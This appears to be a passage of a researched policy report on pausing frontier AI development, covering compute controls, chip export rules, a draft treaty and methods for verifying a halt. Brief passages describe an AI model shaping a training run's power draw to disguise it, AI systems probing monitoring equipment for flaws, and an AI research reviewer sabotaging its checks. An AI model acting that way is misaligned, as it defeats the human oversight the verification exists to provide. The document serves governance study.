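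Fist and colleagues propose giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI if automated research passes a danger threshold. Incentives are gentler than an order and would be harder to abuse, and they would probably work on a company that was already hesitating. A company that believed it was about to win the race might refuse them, so a plan that depends on stopping every leading developer also needs the power to compel them.

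### Who would control the brakes

A government that can stop AI research has power over anyone who hopes to benefit from AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. A government could halt its critics' projects while allowing its own, or threaten a company with a halt to get favours.

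Misuse of the power to block AI models could also make AI less safe. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory review before release, warns that politicized decisions might let more dangerous models reach the market. An official could block a careful company's model and approve an unsafe one from a company they favour.

One of Carlsmith's main concerns about capability restraint, especially international restraint, is that it could concentrate power. He is more optimistic about regulation within a country, because solving coordination problems among private actors is a basic function of a state. Leaving the decision to companies doesn't spread power very widely either, because a handful of executives then decide for everyone.

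Legislators can reduce the danger by dividing the power. In Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would assess the model, a department would bring the case and a court would decide. Amodei's earlier proposal limited the grounds for blocking a model to four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism. But these safeguards take time, and research could continue during the litigation. One compromise would let an agency stop a training run at once but require it to get a court's approval within a few weeks.

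Le Pogam also expects the rules to favour incumbents, who can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. Amodei would apply his principles only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would escape them. But a newcomer would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders, when it might have far less revenue than they do. The wait need not favour incumbents, because it could cover only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does. It would then slow the leaders and leave followers free to catch up.

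The concern about who writes the rules has some support. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety in return for a federal standard that thezvi considered too weak. After criticism, the company said it would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei argues that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas.

Some critics think he still asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban would remove the option to resume development, and opponents of any halt fear that a temporary one would also become permanent.

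### Whether a temporary halt would end

Matthew Barnett makes the most developed case for that fear. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that held back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years. Legislators might openly pass such a ban, extend a pause meant to be short, or set standards so strict that nobody could meet them.

His example of an extended pause is Germany. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a policy to close every reactor. His example of excessive standards is the United States, where building a nuclear plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

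Barnett thinks AI would probably follow the same pattern. If regulators demanded proof of safety, a developer might never be able to show that its model wasn't hiding its intentions. Each extension would also increase the sudden jump in capability that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause, which would make the next extension easier to justify.

Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government postponed the phase-out months before the Fukushima accident. After the accident, parliament passed a new law to close the reactors by 2022. An expiry date on the moratorium would not have kept them open, because a majority wanted them closed. Time limits prevent a halt from continuing through inaction, but they cannot bind a later parliament.

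Barnett also lists short-lived moratoriums, including two on biological research. Scientists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on containment rules matched to the danger of each experiment. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain research on making viruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in 2017, when it adopted a process for reviewing proposals. In both cases, researchers could find out what they had to do to resume. Carlsmith's green-lighting is meant to provide this information, which matters more than the length of the first pause.

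The standards must also be achievable, because American nuclear power stalled despite having an approval process. A law could require the regulator to weigh the risk of continuing against the downsides of further delay, rather than demand proof of safety. It could also set a deadline for each decision and let developers appeal. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a version of this from Amodei's September essay, in which a model that reached a capability threshold could advance once its developer showed that the model had specific safety properties.

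The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the halt lapses, a company can delay the process until it is free to resume, and an understaffed agency may release a dangerous system by accident. If the halt continues, the agency can keep it going by doing nothing, which is what Barnett fears. A reasonable compromise would continue the halt for one short, fixed period, after which only a court or the legislature could renew it, based on published evidence. Some risk of a permanent ban would remain, but since Barnett wrote, American governments have passed transparency laws and signed a voluntary accord, so the more immediate risk is that nobody can order a halt.

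## Checking whether computing power can be controlled

To stop a company that defies a legal order or operates in another country, a government needs to control something AI research depends on. Compute is the easiest of these inputs to control. Researchers can remember algorithms and copy data easily, but a frontier model requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which officials can count, track and switch off.

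### Why compute is the usual point of control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors they contain, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips use. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, which the chips also need. China is developing its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

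Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Another advantage of compute limits is that a regulator could refuse a training run before it starts. A developer can estimate in advance how much computation a run will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the resulting model will be able to do. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit can be checked only once training is under way, but perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which compute doesn't.

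### From the factory to the data centre

The earliest point at which governments can control computing power is chip manufacturing. The United States and the Netherlands already restrict sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Nobody runs an international register of chip production or sets quotas for it, though researchers have proposed both.

The US government requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and since November 2026 it has also required one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress may soon go further. Three chip bills are not yet law, but in early December party leaders agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher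 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would tighten the limits on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.

The tracking could include site audits, statements from the owner, and chips that signal their own location. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia will now require foreign "neoclouds", which rent out AI chips, to use software that can show the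 US government where the chips are, which largely settles the argument over feasibility.

Export rules stopped companies in China from buying the best chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on them in Southeast Asia, which became a leading importer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. That equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

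This rule is the closest thing to a precedent for a halt, because it governs how an owner uses chips that have already left the factory. A data centre abroad may need permission to serve a new customer even if it installed the chips earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing time fell outside its export rules, and that it supported a bill to extend its authority. A court could conclude that BIS needed that bill to have the authority for this rule.

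| Stage | Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Export limits on chipmaking machines | In force against China |
| Production | International register of output, quotas | Design |
| Export | Licence | In force for China and other listed countries |
| Delivery | Location check | Nvidia software for some foreign customers; legal requirement before Congress |
| Rental | Licence and customer checks | In force for large amounts of compute going to companies from restricted countries |
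| Use | Limits built into the chip | Design |
| Use | International site inspection | Design |
| Shutdown | Remote deactivation | Design, though an owner can cut the power |

The controls in force are meant to keep compute away from China. None of them limits what an American company does with chips in the United States, so they could help an American halt only indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

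However, a government may not need special chips to halt training within its own borders. The largest data centres have known addresses and owners, and officials with the legal power could visit them to confirm that a training run had stopped, or have the electricity cut off. Built-in controls matter more when the owner is hiding chips, the site is abroad, or the government wants to stop training but let customers keep using existing models.

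### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They consider relying on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, so their plan calls for restraint now. Someone who favours deferral could still adopt the treaty's mechanisms with higher limits.

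The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The total FLOP in a training run measures the run's size.

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must disclose its code and data beforehand and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run.
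- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- For models that already existed when the agreement began, further training above 10²³ is illegal.

The upper limit is below the 2025 frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms will improve.

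The draft also covers any cluster of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared sites that inspectors can visit. It would also have to submit a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

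Much would remain legal. People could keep using existing chatbots, and companies could develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis. The coalition could exempt some larger training runs, such as those for self-driving cars or safety evaluations. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the output.

### What a threshold would catch

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers can use for training. If a run achieves half of that, as Scher and colleagues assume, each chip contributes about 8.55 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The length of a run is therefore

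days = FLOP / (number of chips × 8.55 × 10¹⁹)

The limit of 10²⁴ is about 11,700 chip-days. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 750 | 3.7 hours | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

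The first row explains the 16-chip rule. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could reach the monitoring threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level. The second row is roughly how much compute a Chinese company can rent under the BIS rule before its supplier needs a licence. That much compute could exceed MIRI's limit in about 16 days, so a rule that slows a competitor can still be far too loose to enforce a halt.

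At the largest sites, a prohibited training run could finish within three hours, before anyone noticed. A register that owners update every 90 days is too slow to prevent this, so inspectors have to approve runs in advance and monitor the chips continuously.

### The "Pause Button"

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting any training run above a set amount of compute. They would intervene at three points:

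- **Technical:** chips would enforce limits on how much computation they do, how many other chips they connect to, or where the finished model can run.
- **Traceability:** registers would follow chips and the equipment for making them, and cloud companies would check who their large customers are.
- **Regulatory:** governments would license exports and set quotas for chip production.

They compare these to the legs of a tripod, since the system would be liable to collapse if any one were missing. For example, under their proposal for offline licensing, each chip would come with a budget of computation and would shut down or slow severely after using it up, unless an authority issued a new licence. Manufacturers would probably build in this feature only if the law required it, and the authority would need a register to know which chips exist and who has them. Even with the law and the register,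 officials might learn of an illegal run only after it had finished if the chips had no built-in limit. Someone must also set the rules, enforce them and check compliance at each point.

The smaller each chip's budget, the sooner the button takes effect. Suppose 10,000 H100s each receive enough for 30 days of training, and the authority decides to halt development the day after renewing their licences. The chips could still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times MIRI's limit. With a one-day budget, they would stop just short of that limit. Short licences are therefore much safer, but an authority that had to renew them daily could shut down a data centre by accident, or control its owner by threatening to refuse renewal.

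Licensing also affects more than training, because a chip without a licence can't serve customers either. Limits on the connections between chips are more selective. Training generally needs chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model) does, so slow connections can hold back training while customers continue to use existing models.

Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that much of the technology isn't ready. Developers could add offline licensing to existing chips through firmware, the basic software that controls a device, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. A sealed module that monitors everything the chip does would be much harder to defeat, but nobody has yet built one suitable for wide use.

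### What compute control misses

Reinforcement learning is one weak point. The MIRI draft counts it as training, but inspectors could have trouble recognising it because the model spends much of its time producing answers for scoring, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Developers might also divide the training into several runs that each stay under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposed solution in which each chip issues a digital receipt for its work. An inspector could then add up all the computation that went into a model since the start of its training, though this would depend on the sealed modules.

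Existing models could also continue doing AI research. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were clearly capable enough for this to matter much. That view is harder to hold now that METR has guessed that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

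Small experiments would be very hard to police. If each half-hour training run in Chen and colleagues' August study used a single H100, it took less than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than 1/5,000 of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Capability experiments can be just as small, which is why the draft bans some research directly.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between chips. They conclude that limits on connections may soon become much less useful. If a group hid 100 clusters of 16 H100s each and linked them over the internet, the clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week at full efficiency. The chips would have cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids this because it treats linked chips as a single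 cluster, but inspectors would have to find clusters small enough that intelligence services might well miss them.

Finally, many chips are already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even if new ones soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Owners of old chips could also refuse a firmware update that added tracking or limits.

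Smuggling makes computing power harder to control. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. Whether or not the allegations are true, an export licence relies on the buyer's honesty after the chips arrive, unless someone checks where they are.

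These gaps matter less for a short halt. Hidden clusters and small experiments are poor substitutes for a data centre with 100,000 chips, so shutting down the large sites would probably slow frontier AI development considerably for some months. A halt lasting several years would give people time to exploit the gaps.

### What has to be built beforehand

Some controls take longer to build than a crisis is likely to allow. The estimates below assume that work starts promptly and goes reasonably well.

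| Control | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the large data centres | Days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
| Registering and consolidating clusters above 16 H100s | 120 days, as a treaty deadline | Scher and colleagues |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under a year of research | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Offline licensing through firmware | Within a year | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
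| Chip mechanisms that resist a state's covert tampering | Two to five years to develop | Scher and colleagues |
| Getting those mechanisms into use | One to two more years by retrofitting tracked chips; perhaps four by making new ones | Scher and colleagues |

The most secure option would therefore take three to seven years, even with retrofitting. If OpenAI builds an automated AI researcher by its target date of March 2028, about 15 months from now, a halt soon afterwards would have to depend on cruder methods, such as inspectors at known sites, slow connections, firmware that a determined owner could defeat, and cutting the power.

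American law is unlikely to speed this up much. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require basic tracking. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years, and the department could decide not to require them at all. If that version became law this month, the later deadline would fall in December 2030, though the department could act before either deadline.

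The most urgent task is the register, because inspectors cannot visit chips they don't know about and the shorter retrofitting estimate depends on someone already tracking them. The register is much easier to compile before a crisis, while owners have little reason to hide anything. If work on it began only once a halt started, an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about a hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI's 120-day deadline. Rehman notes that the bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. A cheap way to start would be to make that record compulsory and add the large clusters inside the United States.

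## Checking whether rivals could verify each other's halt

A register covers only the chips that owners declare, and a government that meant to cheat would leave some out. Before the United States or China stopped its own frontier work in return for the other's promise, its officials would want good evidence that

1. the declared data centres do only permitted work;
2. no large undeclared data centres exist;
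3. nobody is doing banned research.

Some ways of getting this evidence need the other side's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use without a deal (such as satellites and spies), those that require the other country to agree to admit inspectors, and those that require an agreement about advanced hardware.

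### What happens at declared sites

The simplest check is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors could start counting immediately. The paper also considers chips that report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits but require more development. However, verifying a halt requires knowing what the chips are being used for, which a count doesn't show.

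Inspectors can audit a developer's training records to check what it has trained. The developer would keep the code, the data and a series of saved versions of the model for every large run. Inspectors would pick two consecutive saved versions at random, repeat the training from the first, and check that it produces the second. This would expose a false description of a run but not a run that the developer left out of the records.

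To catch an omission, inspectors can compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. But a run at the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would use only about 4% of what 10,000 H100s can do in a month. An operator could easily blame a gap of that size on idle chips or failed jobs. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya concludes that totals are too coarse and that inspectors need evidence about each piece of work.

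One check is to measure the machines' electricity use from outside. Training AI models and using them tend to draw power in different patterns, so a change could prompt an inspection. But an operator can disguise the pattern by rearranging the calculations. In an informal experiment in 2026, an AI model organised a real training run so that a graph of the chip's power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. Readings from the chip itself are even weaker evidence, because its owner can falsify them.

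### How to look for hidden sites

Investigators can use sales records to trace each chip from the factory to its last known owner, or use satellite images and signs of heavy power use to find the sites where chips are running. MIRI's treaty team estimates that the search becomes less reliable below about 10,000 H100s.

Sales records don't reveal the real buyer when someone else makes the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports on a New York Times analysis of 3,800 Chinese military procurement records for high-end chips and computing, which found about 500 instances of units seeking Nvidia hardware. These requests don't prove that the chips were delivered, and the records go back to 2019, before the export controls. But they do show that many military units wanted the chips, and a military is well placed to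 hide them.

A secret data centre also needs staff, who may reveal its existence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, rates whistleblowers and intelligence as probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He models rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For informants in a dictatorship, he suggests asylum that extends to their families. This is sensible, but someone inside a closed military site may have no safe way to contact anybody.

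Inspectors could also interview scientists and officials, as they may under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Interviewees might lie convincingly, and Scher notes that lie detectors have not been shown to be reliable for screening. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Demanding an inspection implies a serious accusation, which a government may hesitate to make on partial evidence, especially if an inspection that found nothing would embarrass it.

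Intelligence can also produce false alarms. Before the 2003 war, American and British agencies were far too confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A similar mistake about a secret data centre could end a halt that both sides were observing.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out how these methods might fit together. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal shortly before AI systems take over AI research. The group recommends this course but expects events to go differently.

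Plan A defers alignment and includes a halt. AI development continues at a restrained pace until the mid-2030s, when both countries pause at systems roughly as capable as the best human experts. Researchers then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment until about 2040. If they haven't solved the problem by then, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it.

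Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains the arrangements for checking compliance:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. They tell the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends auditors to the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large sites. The AI Futures Project expects to find 98.5% of them.
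3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors can inspect.
4. They install equipment there that monitors what the chips are doing.

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first set would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time is therefore a much bigger obstacle than money. An adequately funded project that began now would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, a period that includes OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. In the scenario, the two countries therefore start with a crude stopgap agreement and improve it later.

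Kokotajlo's group wants research to be almost completely open. Companies would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, along with live logs from the data centres where they do research. Customers' conversations would remain private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could do a great deal between visits. A small team of auditors might also miss that an experiment described as alignment research was really making a model more capable. Researchers at a rival company would be much better at noticing this and would have every reason to complain.

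The plan also provides for the deal's collapse. A renewed race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped, because the world would have many more chips by then. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory.

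### Criticisms of Plan A, and the replies

Even if 98.5% of the chips were found, the remainder could be large. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to exceed MIRI's training limit in about two hours. Plan A tolerates this because its aim is less demanding than MIRI's. It seeks to make a hidden project too slow to overtake the open ones, and estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It tests the idea on an imagined Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, working out the project's electricity supply, smuggled chips and likely rate of progress.

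That estimate depends on algorithms improving slowly. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a project with 1.5% of the chips could match the starting capacity of all the others in about four years. It would probably take longer, because a small project has fewer chips for experiments. But the planned pause lasts around five years, so the safety margin may be smaller than the estimate of a decade suggests.

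Kokotajlo replies that people can't consistently fear hidden projects and feel relaxed about the present. If a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in months with their far larger data centres. This is a good argument for making a deal, but it doesn't make the deal any safer, because Plan A's monitoring would fail if small clusters were that powerful.

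Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different worry, about cheating at declared sites. If detection took several days, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its model elsewhere before losing its data centres. The cheat could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping with this. On speed, Kokotajlo answers that outsiders would read live logs and so notice a dangerous experiment as early as anyone could. That works for experiments that appear in the logs, but a cheat who attacked the monitoring equipment would be trying to keep its experiments out of them.

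Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, doubted that a country would carry out the threat to destroy a rival's data centres, since it would lose its own in return and damage its economy. He answered that these losses are deliberate, and that governments should accept them only to stop something worse and use tariffs or ordinary diplomacy for lesser disputes. A country could still cheat by advancing in steps that are each too small to justify destruction.

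Supporters sometimes call the arrangement trustless, meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties must still trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right that "trustless" is an overstatement, although cross-checks reduce how much trust is needed. For example, a false declaration is riskier if the other side already has the factory's sales records.

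Even if monitoring were perfect, people would still have to judge what it found. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will examine something dangerous and approve it. His main safeguard is public criticism from scientists and competitors. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay written with AI help, observes that in the failures the scenario's authors imagine, the monitoring usually works but officials explain the warning away.

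Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. But the odds are low mostly for political reasons, and the verification methods would also be useful in a less ambitious agreement.

### Why research is harder to verify than hardware

A long halt also needs limits on research, because better algorithms can make up for a lack of chips, and these limits are much harder to check than limits on chips. Scher considers only how governments could confirm that banned research had stopped, not which research they should ban.

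Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI's draft treaty would not require owners to declare a cluster that small, since its limit is 16 H100s.

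Other facts help the inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers must test the promising ones on bigger clusters, which are easier to find. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, and most people obey the law. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative.

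His paper lists 28 measures, and they fall into four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared companies and laboratories | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
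| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Limits on building and sharing AI that can do AI research |

The resident auditors have a precedent in American nuclear power, where government inspectors have worked full-time at every plant since 1978. Scher would prefer, though, to leave most of the routine checking to an AI system, which would read a company's code and experiment logs and report to human inspectors only whether it had found banned research. This would keep the company's secrets private unless there was a problem.

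Relying on AI to review research is awkward for anyone who has deferred alignment. Inspectors would need the AI to judge research honestly during a halt that exists because people don't yet know how to make AI reliable. The difficulties Scher lists include sabotage by the reviewing system and users who trick it. A weak, well-understood model would be safer for this job than a frontier model, but easier to fool.

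To get around the problem of tiny experiments, Scher proposes that inspectors review every large training run on declared chips for methods that nobody knew before the halt. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would need thousands to get the full benefit, and any declared data centre would refuse the job or expose it. The check fails if the team has a large secret data centre, so Scher considers such sites the hardest problem, and the search for hidden chips matters even for controlling ideas.

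Automated research makes secret projects harder to detect. At present, a secret project needs skilled people, and any of them might talk, disappear from public life or attract a spy's attention. Once AI can do the work, the project needs little except chips and a copy of a capable model. Intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but it helps only where inspectors have access. Developers who defer alignment are trying to build these automated researchers, so their success would make a later halt harder to verify. An agreement to stop before AI can do this research could rely much more on whistleblowers and interviews than one made afterwards.

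The same measures could also do harm even if there were no AI project to find. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is low for whistleblower protection and high for software that monitors scientists' computers.

### The conflict between openness and security

Rivals have found it hard to verify agreements about much simpler technologies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, although doing so would save both sides money. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country being monitored. For example, an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where to attack them. When one side needs more openness than the other can safely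 allow, no agreement is possible, even if both want one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

Verification can reveal sensitive information to a rival, and this problem is especially bad for AI. A valuable algorithm may be short enough to remember, so an inspector who reads training code to confirm that it is legal can take the idea home, which isn't possible with a missile. A register of data centres would also give each country a list of the other's most valuable targets.

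Plan A mostly accepts the exposure by making the research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, argues that this would make enforcement almost trivial because outsiders could see the research for themselves. Full transparency would also force powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The author therefore expects a more limited system in which independent auditors see what the public cannot. If that is right, Plan A would lose the public access to research that Kokotajlo relies on to detect dangerous experiments quickly.

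Openness might even defeat the purpose of a halt. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers who publish freely will discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He proposed restricting such knowledge to people with security clearances and stationing Chinese researchers in American laboratories, and vice versa. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases, though he is open to them if there is political will. Another participant pointed out that under the commenter's scheme both governments would learn of the algorithm and could each run it in secret. Neither arrangement is safe if that discovery is close, but openness seems the better choice if it is distant, because it helps alignment researchers as well as inspectors.

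### Verification that keeps secrets

Engineers are trying to reduce the conflict by proving narrow facts without revealing anything else. Cankaya's working paper describes one such system for an existing data centre:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between the machines.
2. Each tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The rival government receives only the hashes, and the data stays with its owner.
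3. Later, the rival picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data to a sealed computer system with no outside connection, and can't substitute false data because the hash would no longer match.
4. That system repeats the original calculation and releases an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

Neither country has to trust a chip that the other made, because each can check the results on its own machines. Random checks also keep the cost down. If inspectors examine a fraction f of all pieces of work and n of them are forbidden, the chance of catching at least one is

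1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one piece of computation in every 100,000 is examined, a cheat who runs 300,000 forbidden pieces has a 95% chance of being caught. Cankaya counts each pass of data through a model as a separate piece, so a large training run would involve far more than 300,000.

The system must also avoid accusing honest operators. Cankaya expects it to check millions of pieces of work every day. If a random hardware fault spoiled one check in a million, inspectors would get at least one false alarm a day. Treating every alarm as cheating would soon end the agreement, but inspectors who got used to dismissing alarms could miss real cheating. The two countries would need to agree on a way to investigate alarms that reliably tells accidents from cheating. Cankaya hasn't designed that procedure yet and asks for help with it.

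The other weak point is the building. Someone could bypass a tap or swap a device during construction, so guards, cameras and surprise inspections are still necessary. An attacker could also practise on a secret copy of the equipment before tampering with the real site.

For declared data centres, this design is a promising answer to Coe and Vaynman. A rival could learn that a site had only run approved models without learning how those models work. The design is a weaker answer for banned research, since the two sides would have to define the ban precisely enough for a machine to apply it. It doesn't help with undeclared sites, because a country can only show that a military base contains no data centre by letting someone look around the base. The conflict between openness and security therefore remains strongest at undeclared sites, where Scher thinks the danger is greatest.

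In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is hopeful that near-term research and government policy could lower the costs and security risks of later agreements. He expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A halt on frontier training avoids most of that difficulty because training happens in large fixed buildings.

### What existed by late 2026

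| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible with ordinary equipment, once a country admits inspectors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Long established in other fields |
| Network taps with repeated calculation | Pilot in progress on one rack of chips |
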